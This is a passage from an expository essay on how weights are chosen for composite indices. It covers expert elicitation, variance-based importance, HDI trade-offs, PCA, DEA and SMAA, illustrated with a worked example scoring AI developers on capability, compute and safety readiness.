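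The budget allocation and AHP weights put 11 of the 253 pairs among the 23 countries in opposite order, a Kendall distance of 0.04. Replacing equal weights with the budget allocation weights also reverses 11 pairs. How the researchers questioned their experts therefore affected the ranking as much as whether they used the experts' budget allocations or equal weights. The Netherlands comes 6th with equal weights, 8th with budget allocation and 11th with AHP. South Korea rises from 5th to 4th to 2nd because it scores well on the two indicators that AHP weights heavily.

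No one can say which of the two columns is closer to what the experts thought, because people may spread points evenly when asked to divide them and may exaggerate when given a scale that runs up to nine.

### Disagreement inside a panel

An early use of budget allocation by the Joint Research Centre shows how much individual experts can differ. The European Commission wanted an index of how ready European firms were for electronic business. At a meeting in Paris in October 2003, 14 experts from different countries each divided 100 points among indicators of the adoption of digital technology and another 100 among indicators of its use. *Sensitivity Analysis of the e-Business Readiness Composite Indicator* (Tarantola, Nardo and colleagues, 2005) printed every expert's answers.

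The first four of the six indicators of use received average weights of 20, 19, 19 and 22, which looks like a panel that saw little to choose between them. One of the four was the share of firms whose ordering systems link automatically to their other internal systems. Five experts gave it nothing and the other nine gave it between 20 and 40 points. Its average of 19 is a weight that no member of the panel chose, or came close to choosing except for the two who gave it 20. (Twelve of the 14 experts gave points to exactly four of the six indicators, so some of the zeros may reflect a convention of the exercise and not a belief that the indicator was worthless.)

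The published weights and data also show that the choice of expert can change which country ranks higher. On the adoption indicators, Ireland had more firms online than Italy (83 per cent against 74) and more with websites (53 against 46), while Italy had more with broadband (15 against 9). Seven of the 14 experts' weights put Ireland ahead on adoption and seven put Italy ahead. The average of the 14 puts Ireland ahead by 0.8 points. The Irish expert, who gave half the points to broadband, is one of the seven whose weights favour Italy. Ireland scores higher on every indicator of use, so it leads under all 14 sets of weights once those indicators are added.

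For seven of the eight countries with some missing data, the choice of expert accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the score, far more than the guesses used to fill in the missing data. Tarantola and colleagues conclude that index builders should keep each expert's weights separate, because people differ in their aims and interests.

Dialga and Thi Hang Giang interpret their panel's answers more optimistically. They emailed 21 people, who were researchers at the University of Nantes and professionals working in the field, and asked them to divide 100 points among the economic, social and environmental dimensions of sustainable development "according to the importance you give to each of them".

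| | Economic | Social | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Average | 31 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Highest | 60 | 50 | 50 |

The individual answers suggest that the experts disagreed, although the researchers took the closeness of averages and medians as a sign that views converged. Six people put the social dimension first, four the economic and three the environmental. Another four tied the social with the environmental, and the remaining four split their points evenly, to within a point. A typical respondent would have had to move 12 points to reach an even split, but the average is only two points away from one because opposed opinions cancelled out.

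Since the average weights were nearly equal, they hardly changed the ranking, and no country moved more than two places from its position under equal weights. The individual experts' weights changed it much more. Qatar, which had the highest income and the highest emissions of the 15 countries, ranked 13th under the average weights. It ranked first under the weights of a respondent who gave the economy 60 points, and last under those of another who gave the economy 20 and the environment 50. Germany ranked first under 20 of the 21 sets of weights. A reader who sees only the average weights cannot tell that Qatar's position depends much more than Germany's on which expert is asked.

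### What averaging does

In a linear index, the experts' average weights give each item the average of the scores it would get under each expert's weights. The item with the highest average can be one that no expert's weights put first. Suppose one expert gives safety readiness 10 of 100 weight points and another gives it 70, and each splits the rest evenly between capability and compute. The first expert's weights put developer A on top, with a score of 81.75, and the second's put C on top, with 77.25. Averaging the weights gives safety readiness 40 points, and B wins with 67.5, while A and C each score 64.5.

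B may be a sensible compromise for someone who wants an item that everybody can accept, but it will mislead someone who wants to know what the experts believe about the leader. The builder has to say which of these purposes the index serves. Repeating the allocation until the experts converge does not solve the problem, since they may converge because they have learned something or because they want to finish.

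### Distortions in the answers

Even an expert with settled priorities can give weights that misstate them. In a min-max index, a weight is the value of moving from the worst score to the best, so it should shrink if the distance between them shrinks. In the swing-weighting example, suppose the lowest safety score were 60 instead of 30. The rise to 90 would be half as large, and an expert who values every point equally should give it 50 instead of 100. The weight on safety readiness would then fall from 0.455 to 0.294. An expert who keeps the old weight in effect doubles the value of each point of safety readiness relative to the other indicators.

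The Nantes question made this error hard to avoid, because it named three dimensions but gave no ranges. Qatar had both the worst emissions and the best income. Without Qatar, the income range would shrink to 64 per cent of its length and the emissions range to 38 per cent. The same weights would then make a tonne of carbon dioxide offset about 1.7 times as much income as before. This calculation does not show how people would have answered if they had seen the ranges. Testing that would mean asking the same people under two different ranges.

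A pull towards equal weights is harder to demonstrate. Three of the 21 Nantes respondents gave exact thirds, and three of the 14 experts in Paris gave 25 points to each of four indicators of use. Some of them may have believed in equal weights, and others may have had no opinion and chosen the easy answer, but the points are the same either way. The wider spread of the AHP weights is consistent with budget allocation drawing people towards equal weights, but doesn't prove it.

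If some experts do start from an even split, their weights will depend partly on the list of indicators. If the builder divides safety readiness into two indicators, say testing before release and response to incidents, such an expert's points for safety rise from a third of the total to half, though their view of safety has not changed. Separate budgets fix the balance even more firmly. In Paris, adoption and use each had their own 100 points, so they received equal total weight whatever the experts thought of them.

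Rankings can also depend on who is on the panel. Ireland's narrow lead over Italy on adoption depends on the Spanish, Latvian and Luxembourg experts, who gave 30 to 40 points to the share of firms online. Without those three, Italy is slightly ahead on average. The Institute advises index builders to gather experts with a wide range of knowledge and concerns, and to take special care over the population they sample from. It also warns that weights that suit one region may not suit another.

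Experts may also answer a different question from the one intended. Nardo and colleagues give the example of someone who puts more weight on ozone emissions because governments have done too little about them. That weight measures urgency, so it ought to fall once governments act, even if ozone is still as harmful.

### How defenders of elicitation reply

Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2006), in *An Introduction to 'Benefit of the Doubt' Composite Indicators*, observe that critics often use disagreement over weights to undermine the credibility of composite indicators. Defenders can answer that asking experts does not create the disagreement. The 14 experts in Paris would have differed about broadband even if nobody had asked them, and an index with equal weights would have hidden their disagreement.

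There is some evidence that panels can agree. In 1991, 400 German experts allocated a budget to indicators of air pollution, and the Institute reports very consistent results even though some experts came from industry and others from the environmental sector. Nardo and colleagues add that opinion polls in different countries and years have produced similar weights for certain environmental problems, which suggests that the public's priorities are not random. Neither account gives figures for the spread between individuals, and the Nantes panel shows that this spread can be large even when averages are similar. The German experts were also weighing indicators of one fairly technical problem, so their agreement is weak evidence that experts would agree on how much safety preparation makes up for a lack of computing power.

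Most of the distortions come from how the question is asked, and a builder can correct some of them. Swing weighting states each indicator's range, choice experiments avoid the word "importance", and AHP checks for contradictions. A builder can also ask about the same indicators under two groupings and see whether the weights change. These methods take more of the experts' time, which may be why the quick division of 100 points remains common, so I would not count its popularity as evidence that it works.

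The reply these studies support most is to stop averaging the experts' weights. When Nardo and colleagues tested the Technology Achievement Index, they drew one expert at a time and used that person's complete set of weights, to avoid combinations that no expert would have advocated. Tarantola and colleagues did the same for an index of electronic business. Germany's range of scores overlapped with those of almost all the other countries, so its place was uncertain. But Denmark, Finland and Sweden ranked above Spain, Greece and Italy whichever expert supplied the weights.

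## The view that stated weights do not measure importance

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) argues that the weights in a linear index do not measure how much each indicator influences the results. They only set the rates at which gains on one indicator offset losses on another. An indicator's influence also depends on how widely the items differ on it and how it correlates with the other indicators. If a panel gives safety readiness 20 of its 100 points and the builder uses 0.20 as the weight, most readers will assume that safety readiness accounts for a fifth of the result, but its actual share may be larger or smaller. An index can therefore misrepresent a panel's priorities even if the builder copies the panel's weights exactly.

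Under some other methods, weights do act as measures of importance. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo's *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* gives the example of a voting method that goes back to Condorcet. The builder compares items two at a time and gives each indicator's whole weight to whichever item scores higher on it, however small the lead. The final ranking is the one with the most total weight supporting its pairwise orderings. In the invented example, the items rank A, B, C on capability and compute, and C, B, A on safety readiness. The final ranking is therefore A, B, C when safety readiness has less than half the weight, and C, B, A when it has more. In the weighted average, B overtook A at a safety weight of one third, because the sizes of the gaps counted too. The voting method ignores those sizes, which is a serious drawback if they are meaningful.

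### Measuring effective importance

Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who averages three uncorrelated indicators of her staff's work: publications, teaching and administration. Each has a weight of one third, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others 1. Publications therefore account for 7/9 of the variance in the average, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these two, which must be a slip, because its own formula makes the shares of uncorrelated indicators sum to 1.) Standardising the indicators first solves this problem but does not change the correlations between them.

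To measure effective importance in general, the paper uses Karl Pearson's correlation ratio:

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[y\mid x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the index and $E[y\mid x_i]$ is the average index score among items with a given value of indicator $i$. The ratio is the share of the index's variance that one would expect to disappear if every item had the same value on that indicator. To estimate it, Paruolo and colleagues plot the index against the indicator, fit a smooth curve and divide the variance of the fitted values by the variance of the index. The curve can bend, so the ratio picks up relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss. If the relationship is a straight line, the ratio is the squared correlation between indicator and index:

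$$S_i=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j s_j r_{ij}\right)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y)=\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j s_i s_j r_{ij}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of indicator $j$ and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between indicators $i$ and $j$.

Suppose the index again combines capability, compute and safety readiness, now standardised across a larger group of developers, with a weight of one third each. Capability and compute correlate at 0.85, and safety readiness correlates with neither. The variance of the index is (3 + 2 × 0.85)/9, or 0.522. For capability, the sum in the numerator is (1 + 0.85)/3, or 0.617, and its square is 0.380. Capability therefore explains 0.380/0.522 of the variance, or 73 per cent, and so does compute. Safety readiness explains 0.111/0.522, or 21 per cent. Capability is more than three times as important as safety readiness, although their weights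 are equal. To make all three equally important, the builder would have to give safety readiness a weight of about 0.48 and the others 0.26 each.

The three shares add up to 167 per cent because the variation that capability and compute share counts towards both. Developers with high capability mostly have a lot of compute too, so holding capability fixed would also remove most of the variation in compute. Negative correlations can bring the total below 100 per cent. To compare the shares with weights, Saltelli and colleagues rescale them to sum to 1, which gives 0.44, 0.44 and 0.13 in this example.

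A measure introduced by Stanley and Wang in 1968 avoids the double counting. It divides the covariance between the index and an indicator's weighted score by the variance of the index, and the results always sum to 1 (0.39, 0.39 and 0.21 here). Paruolo and colleagues reject it because it can be negative, and a negative number cannot be a share of variance. But a negative value is a useful warning that an indicator tends to fall as the index rises, which the correlation ratio cannot show. With the panel's weights in the original example of three developers, safety readiness has a correlation of −0.93 with the index, so the safer developers score lower overall. Squaring the correlation removes the sign and shows only that safety readiness explains 86 per cent of the index's variance.

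### What the test found in six indices

Paruolo and colleagues applied the correlation ratio to two university rankings, two editions of the Human Development Index (HDI), an index of African governance and the Sustainable Society Index. For each index, they divided each weight by the largest weight, divided each correlation ratio by that of the most heavily weighted indicator, and recorded the largest gap between the two results. Where several indicators shared the largest weight, they used the one with the highest correlation ratio. The last column of the table shows whether any set of positive weights would give the indicators their stated relative importance.

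| Index | Indicator with the largest gap | Relative weight | Relative importance | Gap | Achievable with positive weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Academic performance per head | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 | No |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinion | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 | No |
| HDI, 2009 | School enrolment | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.63 | No |
| HDI, 2010 | Life expectancy | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | Not tested |
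| Index of African Governance | Human development | 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | No |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable world | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | Yes |

The gap is an imperfect measure because the correlation ratio depends on squared weights. If two indicators are standardised and uncorrelated, one with half the weight of the other has only a quarter of its importance, which produces a gap of 0.25. Squaring can't explain the first three rows, where the less heavily weighted indicators were more important than their weights suggested, and it doesn't affect equal weights. The comparison between the two university rankings is weaker. Paruolo and colleagues call the Shanghai ranking more consistent with its declared weights, but its gap ranges from 0.26 to 0.50 and the other ranking's from 0.29 to 0.55, depending on how closely the curves follow the data.

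In the Times Higher Education ranking, surveys of academics and employers had half the total weight but, after rescaling, 60 per cent of the importance. The ratio of staff to students, which was meant to represent teaching, had a weight of 20 per cent and an importance of 9 per cent. In the 2009 HDI, income had three times the weight of school enrolment, yet income explained 84 per cent of the variance in the index and enrolment 81 per cent. Paruolo and colleagues call the HDI's weights "little more than cosmetic". All four of its indicators correlated with one another at 0.70 or more.

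In the Sustainable Society Index, "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" had equal weights, but the first explained 64 per cent of the variance and the second only 6 per cent. Some of the index's five components correlated negatively, one pair at −0.62, so high scores on one tended to offset low scores on another. The researchers discussed the problem with the index's developers and report that the 2010 edition looked considerably better.

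### Solving for the weights

If the weights don't produce the intended importance, a builder can try to work backwards. In the straight-line case, Paruolo and colleagues show that only one set of weights summing to 1 achieves a given target:

$$w^{*}=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}g}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}g}, \qquad g_i=z_i\,\frac{s_i}{s_1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is now the table of variances and covariances of the indicators and $z_i^2$ is the importance that indicator $i$ should have relative to indicator 1. Because the solution is unique, a negative weight in it means that no set of positive weights can reach the target.

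The example of capability and compute shows why this happens so often. Suppose the builder wants capability to be twice as important as compute. Even if compute has zero weight, capability is only 1/0.85², or 1.38, times as important, because the two correlate at 0.85. To reach a ratio of two, the builder must give compute a negative weight about 0.36 times the size of capability's. Developers would then lose points for having more compute, which makes no sense in an index that treats compute as a good thing.

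Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, extended the method to curved relationships and tried it on three indices. Their computer search adjusts the weights until the rescaled correlation ratios are as close as possible to the target.

The search worked well for the Water Retention Index, which covers 4,789 European drainage basins. Its five indicators had equal weights, but slope was three times as important as groundwater storage. Because the indicators correlated only weakly, moderate changes to the weights made all five equally important. The weight on slope fell to 0.10, the weight on groundwater storage rose to 0.29, and the others changed less.

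The Resource Governance Index compares how 58 countries manage their oil, gas and minerals. Its developers gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each. After rescaling, the importance of reporting practices was only 0.30, barely above the 0.28 for safeguards and quality controls. A search for weights that would make each component's importance match its stated weight produced 1.30 for reporting practices and −0.46 for safeguards. When Becker and colleagues ruled out negative weights, almost all the weight went to reporting practices, but their importance still reached only 0.37. Under those weights, South Africa fell 31 places and Algeria rose 18. Becker and colleagues advise against applying such weights blindly, and recommend the search as a way to learn about an index.

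Their results for the Good Country Index show a deeper problem. The index averages 125 countries' ranks on seven equally weighted components, one of which is international peace and security. That component correlated negatively with the other six, and its rescaled importance was 0.017 instead of the intended 0.143. When negative weights were ruled out, the search cut its weight to zero or nearly zero, yet its measured importance rose to 0.055. With so little weight, the component can be related to the index only through the other six, with which it correlates negatively. Its importance therefore rose because countries with good records on peace now tended to score worse overall, which is unlikely to be what a builder who wanted peace to count for more had in mind.

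Becker and colleagues also divide each correlation ratio into a part that the indicator shares with the others and an unshared part. To find the unshared part, they predict the indicator from all the others and measure how much of the index's variance the residual explains. In the example with equal weights, capability explains 73 percent of the index's variance, but only 6 percentage points of that are unshared. Safety readiness explains 21 percent, none of it shared. Safety readiness is therefore the least important of the three indicators by the full ratio and the most important when only the unshared part counts. Making the three equally important requires a safety weight of 0.48 by the full ratio but only 0.21 by the unshared part. The builder has to choose which kind of importance to aim for, because the data don't determine it.

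Nguyen (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, also found that the measured importance of the 2018 HDI's components depends on whether their correlations are included. With correlations included, life expectancy, education and income had rescaled importance of 0.31, 0.34 and 0.34, close to their equal weights. When only each component's independent contribution was counted, the figures were 0.15, 0.49 and 0.36. Nguyen then searched for weights that would match the independent contributions they produced, and arrived at 0.584 for life expectancy, 0.177 for education and 0.239 for income. Under these weights, Singapore rose from 12th to 4th and Japan from 20th to 10th.

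Life expectancy received the most weight because it had the least independent variation, and the search did not require any judgment about how much longevity matters. A component's contribution grows with the square of its weight, so weight and contribution can match only if each weight is inversely proportional to the component's contribution under equal weights. Dividing 1 by each of Nguyen's three figures and rescaling gives 0.58, 0.18 and 0.24, almost exactly the weights the search found.

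### The price of a year of life

Of the six indices that Paruolo and colleagues tested, the 2010 HDI came closest to its stated weights. Its three components each explained between 84 and 90 per cent of the variance in the index. Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research group, severely criticised the same edition for the rates at which it traded off one component against another.

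The United Nations Development Programme had just replaced the HDI's arithmetic mean with a geometric one, to limit compensation. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out how much extra income per person would make up for losing one year of life expectancy. Income enters the HDI as a logarithm, so with equal weights and a geometric mean the amount is

$$\frac{y\,\ln(y/y_{\min})}{L-L_{\min}}$$

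where $y$ is income per person, $L$ is life expectancy and the minimums are the bottoms of the two scales. Near the bottom of the income scale the logarithm is close to zero, so a small rise in income makes up for a large loss of life. With an arithmetic mean, a year of life would be worth the same fraction of income in every country.

Ravallion's figure for the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, was $0.51, less than 0.3 per cent of annual income per person. For Liberia it was $5.51, or 1.7 per cent. In the richest countries it was about $9,000, typically about a tenth of income. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average incomes differed by a factor of only 460. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents a person and shortened the average life by a year would have raised its HDI. The switch to the geometric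 mean lowered the value of a year of life for all but eight of the 169 countries.

Francisco Rodriguez, defending the new Human Development Index (HDI) for the United Nations, called it "incorrect" to calculate the exchange rates it implies. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion replied that the switch to a geometric mean was itself a decision about exchange rates, so the index's defenders could hardly dismiss them as irrelevant. He is right, because the index implies these rates whether or not anyone calculates them. His complaint about schooling is less convincing. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) objects that the HDI values an extra year of school at many times its economic return, but people may value education for reasons other than income.

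Ravallion proposed an alternative to the HDI from a family of indices by Chakravarty. In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) agreed that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible exchange rates between components but found that the HDI gives more sensible rankings. He traced each fault to a particular axiom and showed how to build an index with neither fault.

Researchers can also ask people for exchange rates directly. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, ran survey experiments with 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries. Both the average and the median answer implied that people would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. But the experiments covered no low-income countries, where the HDI's values were most extreme.

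### Should variance decide?

The 2010 HDI passed the variance test with exchange rates between its components that few people would defend, so a builder can't rely on that test alone. A more basic objection is that importance is a value judgement, and matching weights to variance makes that judgement depend on which countries or companies are in the sample.

Suppose the developers in the worked example become more alike on safety readiness and its standard deviation halves, while everything else stays the same. A builder who keeps the old scale and wants the three indicators to remain equally important must raise the safety weight from 0.48 to 0.65. One point of safety readiness then offsets twice as much capability as before, although nobody has changed their mind about the value of either. Restandardising each year has the same effect even if the weights stay fixed, because one standard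 deviation now covers half as many points. If every developer reached the same safety level, the indicator would explain no variance at any weight, even though safety would still matter.

Paruolo and colleagues could reply that the builder still chooses the target and the data only determine how to reach it. This answers part of the objection, since their method starts from the importance that an index's developers say they want. It does not defend Nguyen's weights, which have no such target. Even with a target, the exchange rates depend on the sample. With three indicators, a builder can choose only two ratios between weights, which can fix the exchange rates or the relative importance, but in general not both.

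Whether a reader needs the weight or the correlation ratio depends on the question. If a university raises its normalised staff-to-student score by one point, its total goes up by 0.20 points before any final rescaling, whatever the correlation ratio. Correlation ratios don't establish which indicator a university should work on first, although Paruolo and colleagues suggest they could help it decide. Universities that are popular with employers may also have strong academic reputations, without an improvement in one causing an improvement in the other. The correlation ratio is more useful for explaining why one university ranks above another, and it would have shown how far the Times Higher Education ranking depended on opinion surveys.

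*Step 5*, a set of training slides by Kovacic from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists both relative importance and trade-offs as meanings of weights. Someone building an index can keep the two meanings separate by asking experts for exchange rates between indicators, as in swing weighting, and then publishing the correlation ratios as a check on which indicators drive the results. Paruolo and colleagues recommend publishing these ratios. The Global Innovation Index goes further and has used weights of 0.5 or 1 since 2012 to balance how much of the variation in scores its indicators explain.

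Paruolo and colleagues advise index builders to consider not combining components that conflict, and Becker and colleagues treat negative correlations as a sign of a conceptual problem. A 2012 review of the Sustainable Society Index similarly recommended showing its components separately. Separate scores avoid a misleading total, but someone who has to choose between a capable developer and a safe one must then decide for themselves how much capability to give up for more safety.

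## The view that no single set of expert weights should be fixed

A builder who does not want to fix one set of expert weights can instead calculate weights from the data, give each ranked item the weights that suit it best, report results under many sets of weights, or publish the indicators separately without a total. All four approaches still require decisions, though not about the weights, that can change the ranking, although supporters often present them as ways to make an index less subjective.

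### Weights from the data

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most across the items. If the builder has standardised the indicators and $R$ is the table of their correlations, the first principal component solves

$$\max_w\ w'Rw \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i^2=1$$

Without the limit on the squared weights, the builder could increase the variance forever by making every weight larger. The solution satisfies $Rw=\lambda w$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $R$ and also the variance of the component. For a single indicator this means

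$$w_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j r_{ij}w_j$$

An indicator therefore gets a large weight if it correlates strongly with other indicators that have large weights. The builder then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The formula does not account for whether an indicator is relevant to what the index is meant to measure.

In the earlier example, capability and compute correlate at 0.85 and safety readiness correlates with neither, so the first principal component gives capability and compute weights of 0.5 each and safety readiness a weight of zero. If safety readiness correlated at 0.1 with both, its weight would be 0.10. If it correlated at −0.1 with both, its weight would be −0.13, and developers would lose points for being safer. Income inequality received almost no weight in Dialga and Thi Hang Giang's sustainability index for the same reason.

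The result also depends on how many indicators of each kind the builder includes. Suppose the builder measures safety readiness in three ways instead of one, and the three measures correlate at 0.85 with one another but not with capability or compute. The three safety indicators then share more variance (an eigenvalue of 2.70) than capability and compute do (1.85), so the first principal component puts all the weight on safety. The choice of indicators has set the weights, as a panel would otherwise do, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much safety matters.

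Principal components make most sense when the indicators are imperfect measurements of the same thing. Imagine three tests of one skill, with independent errors, whose scores correlate with the true skill at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The first component gives them weights of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, and the resulting index correlates with the skill at 0.92, compared with 0.91 for equal weights. That is a small gain, and dropping the weakest test would do better, at 0.95. Even here, the component is a good summary of the test scores but not the best estimate of the skill. (Builders also use principal components to choose indicators, which is a separate question.)

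### The most favourable weights for each item

"Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each country the weights under which it does best, so a country that ranks low can't complain that the weights were unfair to it. The method comes from data envelopment analysis, a technique for comparing the efficiency of firms without reliable prices. Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2006), in *Creating composite indicators with DEA and robustness analysis*, suggest it for the European Union, where member states have different priorities and might reject an index that weighted them all the same way.

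For each item $j$, the analyst solves a linear programme:

$$CI_j=\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i y_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i y_{ik}\le 1\ \text{ for every item } k,\qquad w_i\ge 0$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the value of indicator $i$ for item $j$. The first constraint prevents any item from scoring more than 1 under $j$'s weights. An item scores 1 if some set of weights puts it at the top, alone or tied. A score of 0.8 means that even under its most favourable weights, the item reaches 80 per cent of the best item's total.

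Suppose the index covers only capability and safety readiness, and a fourth developer, D, joins the three from the earlier example.

| | Capability | Safety readiness | Score without limits | Score if safety must supply at least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 1 | 0.78 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

D's best weights are 1/110 on capability and 1/165 on safety readiness. With these weights, D scores 60/110 + 50/165, or 0.85, and each of the others scores exactly 1. D would therefore be behind under any weights. The builder also does not need to normalise the indicators. If someone reports schooling in months instead of years, its weight becomes twelve times smaller and the score stays the same.

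With no limits on the weights, the method scores items with one outstanding strength far too highly. A developer with 95 for capability and 0 for safety readiness would score 1, because all its weight could go on capability. In the Technology Achievement Index, Cherchye and colleagues found that 8 of the 23 countries scored 1 and that 63.5 per cent of all the weights were zero. Singapore was one of the eight, with 85 per cent of its score coming from technology exports.

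To prevent this, they limited the share of a country's score that could come from each indicator:

$$L_i\le \frac{w_i\,y_{ij}}{\sum_h w_h\,y_{hj}}\le U_i$$

The lower limit $L_i$ and the upper limit $U_i$ were the fewest and the most points that any member of the Joint Research Centre's panel had given the indicator. The paper counts 21 panel members, not 20. Patents, for example, had to make up between 5 and 20 per cent of each country's score. Under these limits, only Finland, the United States, Sweden and Japan still scored 1, and Singapore fell from 1 to 0.143.

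The last column of the table shows how a limit can have such a large effect. If safety readiness must supply at least 30 per cent of each score, D is unaffected, because it already gets 36 per cent from safety. A scores only 30 on safety readiness, so it needs a heavy weight there to meet the limit. But C scores 90 on safety readiness, and that weight would push C's score above the maximum of 1, so all of A's weights have to shrink. A falls to 0.78, behind D. Singapore had the same problem with patents and schooling, which each had to supply at least 5 per cent of its score.

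Singapore fell from its original United Nations score of 0.585 to 0.143 in the version with limits. Cherchye and colleagues attribute this largely to their use of raw figures instead of logarithms for telephones and electricity. But they also used raw figures in the version without limits, where Singapore scored 1, so the limits must account for the drop from 1 to 0.143.

The result can depend heavily on who sets the limits. Cherchye and colleagues recalculated the scores 24,576 times, leaving out experts at random, switching between raw figures and logarithms, and sometimes ignoring the most extreme answers. Finland, the United States and Sweden stayed at the top. South Korea, 5th in the original index, had a median rank of 16th, and 73 per cent of the variation in its score came from whether one expert was included. Including or excluding another expert accounted for 70 per cent of the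 variation in Slovenia's score. A limit based on the lowest or highest answer depends on one expert's answer, whereas an average spreads the influence over the whole panel.

Even with limits, similar scores can come from different indicators. Belgium scored 0.616 and New Zealand 0.614, but Belgium got 30 per cent of its score from royalties and New Zealand got none. Benefit of the doubt is most useful for showing that an item does badly under any reasonable weights. It is a poor way to choose among the top items, because they may have the same score for unrelated reasons.

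### Random draws of weights

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) applies many sets of weights to all the items and counts how often each outcome occurs. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) apply it to the Global AI Index in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*. They argue that fixed weights are open to dispute, especially by countries that feel disadvantaged.

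The analyst draws a set of weights at random. With three indicators, the analyst can pick two random points between 0 and 1 and use the lengths of the three resulting pieces as the weights, which makes every possible set of weights equally likely. The analyst then calculates the scores, ranks the items and repeats the process thousands of times. The share of draws in which an item takes a given rank is its rank acceptability index for that rank. The analyst can also average the weights from the draws in which an item came first, to show what someone would have to value to prefer it.

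With the original three developers and three indicators, the shares can be worked out exactly:

| | First | Second | Third | Average weights when first (capability, compute, safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 9% | 36% | 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 |
| B | 15% | 85% | 0% | 0.20, 0.42, 0.38 |
| C | 30% | 6% | 64% | 0.20, 0.17, 0.63 |

The draws give much more information than a single ranking. B is never last, while A and C are each last in more than a third of the draws. But the percentages are shares of possible weights, not probabilities that a developer is the best. Someone who is sure that safety readiness deserves most of the weight has no reason to prefer A just because it ranks first in 55 per cent of the draws.

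Experts who cannot agree on exact weights may still agree on the indicators' order of importance. The analyst can then sort the weights in each draw so that the most important indicator gets the largest weight, the second most important gets the next largest, and so on. If the order is capability, compute, then safety readiness, the developers rank A, B, C in every draw. If the order is safety readiness, capability, then compute, developer C comes first in 90 per cent of draws, B in 10 per cent and A in none.

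However, sorting the draws assumes more than the experts said. The sorted weights average 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, so the most important indicator typically gets more than five times the weight of the least important. A panel that thought the three indicators were almost equally important could have given the same order.

Even with unsorted draws, the builder of an index who uses SMAA has to choose how to draw the weights. Instead of cutting a line into pieces, an analyst might draw three numbers between 0 and 1 and divide each by their sum. This produces fewer extreme weights, though it seems equally neutral. A then comes first in 50 per cent of draws, B in 26 per cent and C in 24 per cent, so B overtakes C. Even when all sets of weights are equally likely, extreme weights become rarer as the number of indicators grows. One indicator gets more than half the total weight in 75 per cent of draws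 with three indicators, but in only 6 per cent with eight.

Campello and colleagues then use Condorcet's pairwise method to turn the results of the draws into a new ranking. In the example, A beats B in 55 per cent of draws and C in 64 per cent, and B beats C in 70 per cent, so the new ranking is A, B, C. This may be convenient for a user who needs one ranking, but it doesn't show that C came first in nearly a third of the draws.

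### Comparisons that hold for every weighting

Some comparisons do not need any draws. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that one item scores at least as high as another under every possible weighting if and only if it is at least as good on every indicator. The difference between the scores of items $x$ and $y$ is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-y_i)$$

If one item is at least as good as another on every indicator, no set of non-negative weights can rank it lower. Foster, McGillivray and Seth call this condition vector dominance. If the leading item is worse on even one indicator, putting all the weight on that indicator reverses the order. In the benefit-of-the-doubt example, B dominates D, so no weighting can put D ahead. The result also holds under any rescaling that keeps each indicator's values in the same order, such as taking logarithms.

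Dominance becomes more common if the builder rules some weights out. As the weights change, the difference between two scores changes at a constant rate, so within a set of weights that has straight edges, the difference is smallest at a corner. If one item is at least level with another at every corner, it is at least level everywhere in the set. For weights that respect the order capability, compute, safety readiness, there are only three corners to check:

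| Weights (capability, compute, safety) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 87.5 | 72.5 | 47.5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 61.7 |

A is ahead of B at two corners and level with it at the third, and both are always ahead of C. These three calculations prove this ranking, whereas thousands of sorted draws could only provide evidence for it.

In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2018) work out the corners when every weight must lie between a minimum and a maximum. With three indicators and limits of 1/6 and 1/2, there are six corners, one for each way of assigning weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With eight indicators, their formula never gives more than 280 corners. They also cover cases where only some weights are fixed. For instance, Mexico's official poverty measure gives half the weight to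 income, and a government might be sure of that half but unsure how to divide the rest.

A yes-or-no test treats a comparison that fails only under absurd weights the same as one that fails after a tiny change. Foster, McGillivray and Seth therefore also measure how robust a comparison is. They mix the original weights $w_0$ with any other set of weights $v$:

$$w=(1-\varepsilon)\,w_0+\varepsilon v$$

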